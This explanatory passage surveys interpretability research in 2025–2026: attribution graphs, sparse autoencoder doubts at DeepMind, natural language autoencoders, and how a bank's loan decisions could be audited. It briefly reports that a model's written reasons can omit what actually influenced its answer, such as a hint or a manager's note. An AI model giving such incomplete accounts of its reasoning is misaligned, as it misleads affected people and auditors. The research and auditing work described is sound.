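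This adds to the hint experiments, which show that a hint changed an answer but not how. However, Lindsey and colleagues already suspected what they would find. Their method also can't explain why the model paid attention to the user's answer, because it takes attention as given.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the published examples are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding one graph takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of only tens of words. A loan file with a long chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

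For an audit, what the method misses matters more than the labour it requires. Lindsey and colleagues think it very likely that their method would miss an important computation, so finding nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a model is safe. A positive finding is more useful because anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the features involved.

### Amodei's scan and DeepMind's doubts

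Amodei was more hopeful. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of faults in a model, and said he would "bet strongly" on reaching it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei feared that even this might be too late, since very powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Amodei also wrote that opacity legally prevents the use of such models in mortgage assessments, where decisions must be explainable. He was partly right, because the reasons that US lenders must give are hard to identify when a language model reads a whole file, but those reasons don't have to describe the model's internal workings. He also had a commercial interest, and said that Anthropic would try to sell interpretability to industries that need explanations.

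By then, enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders was fading at Google DeepMind, where applying them to larger models had once been one of the mechanistic interpretability team's two main goals. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported testing whether the autoencoders' features were useful for a practical task, recognising harmful requests. They compared the features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that researchers fit to labelled examples.

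| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | Nearly perfect, even on new kinds of request |
| Probe using a single feature | Much worse, even on the training examples |
| Probe using about 20 features | Good on familiar kinds of request, clearly worse on new ones |

A linear probe also did worse on the rebuilt activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder had probably lost relevant information. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods did as well as sparse autoencoders on a series of similar tasks.

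A probe has the advantage of being trained to detect a concept chosen in advance. Supporters of sparse autoencoders can reply that their method is meant to discover concepts nobody thought to look for. Smith and colleagues partly agree, since the features had helped them notice that formatting, such as closing brackets, revealed which of their training examples were harmful. LIME had exposed a similar fault in the newsgroup data nine years earlier.

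A more basic doubt is whether the network itself uses the features that sparse autoencoders find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well from the wrong features. Recovering the true features may be easier or harder in real networks, but nobody can check because those features are unknown.

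### Where the laboratories stand in 2026

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to problems on which it could measure progress. They were disappointed by what the ambitious work had achieved, including their own. They now recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as reading the chain of thought.

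Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", and introduces a tool that produces sentences. One language model describes a set of activations in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original.

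*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the descriptions became more informative during training, although nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness. A description can contain enough for the second model to rebuild the activations and still include a false statement, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods. As with a model's own account of itself, the reader has fluent sentences and needs other evidence that they are true.

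On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially away from its old aim of completely decomposing a network. It now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of why models misbehaved. This is compatible with Amodei's goal for 2027, because researchers can detect a fault without understanding the whole network. But neither laboratory now treats a complete account of a model as its main aim. Business interest continues. The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability company.

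### Who could use these explanations

If Aisha's bank used a language model, she could read its stated reasons without technical training, but she could not tell whether they left out the manager's note. The bank would have the same problem when writing a refusal notice, because the model's stated reasons do not prove which information affected its decision. An attribution graph would help Aisha even less, because she has no access to the model's parameters and a graph of hundreds of features is the kind of complex account that the Court of Justice rejected as unintelligible.

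Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked what to check next. Claude suggested visual disturbances, and a graph of the model's internal features included some for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested a symptom of a different illness instead. A doctor could use a short summary of these findings to judge the advice, but this was a textbook case, and somebody else would have to prepare and check the summary.

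An auditor needs only permission to question the model and read its reasoning to run a version of the hint test. She could change only the applicant's race in thousands of loan files and see how often the recommendation changes. The decisions alone would reveal discrimination, and the written reasons would show whether letters based on them would have concealed it. Attribution graphs require the parameters, a trained replacement model and specialists. Amodei thinks it is too early to make companies perform such examinations, and would require them only to disclose how they use interpretability to test models.

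Developers have the access and staff to study their models, and can change a model when they find a fault. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and its interpretability team now helps investigate incidents and explain their causes to the public. When it does so, the company is explaining the behavior of its own product. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can do similar analyses of those models. For Claude, outsiders depend on what Anthropic chooses to publish or lets them examine.
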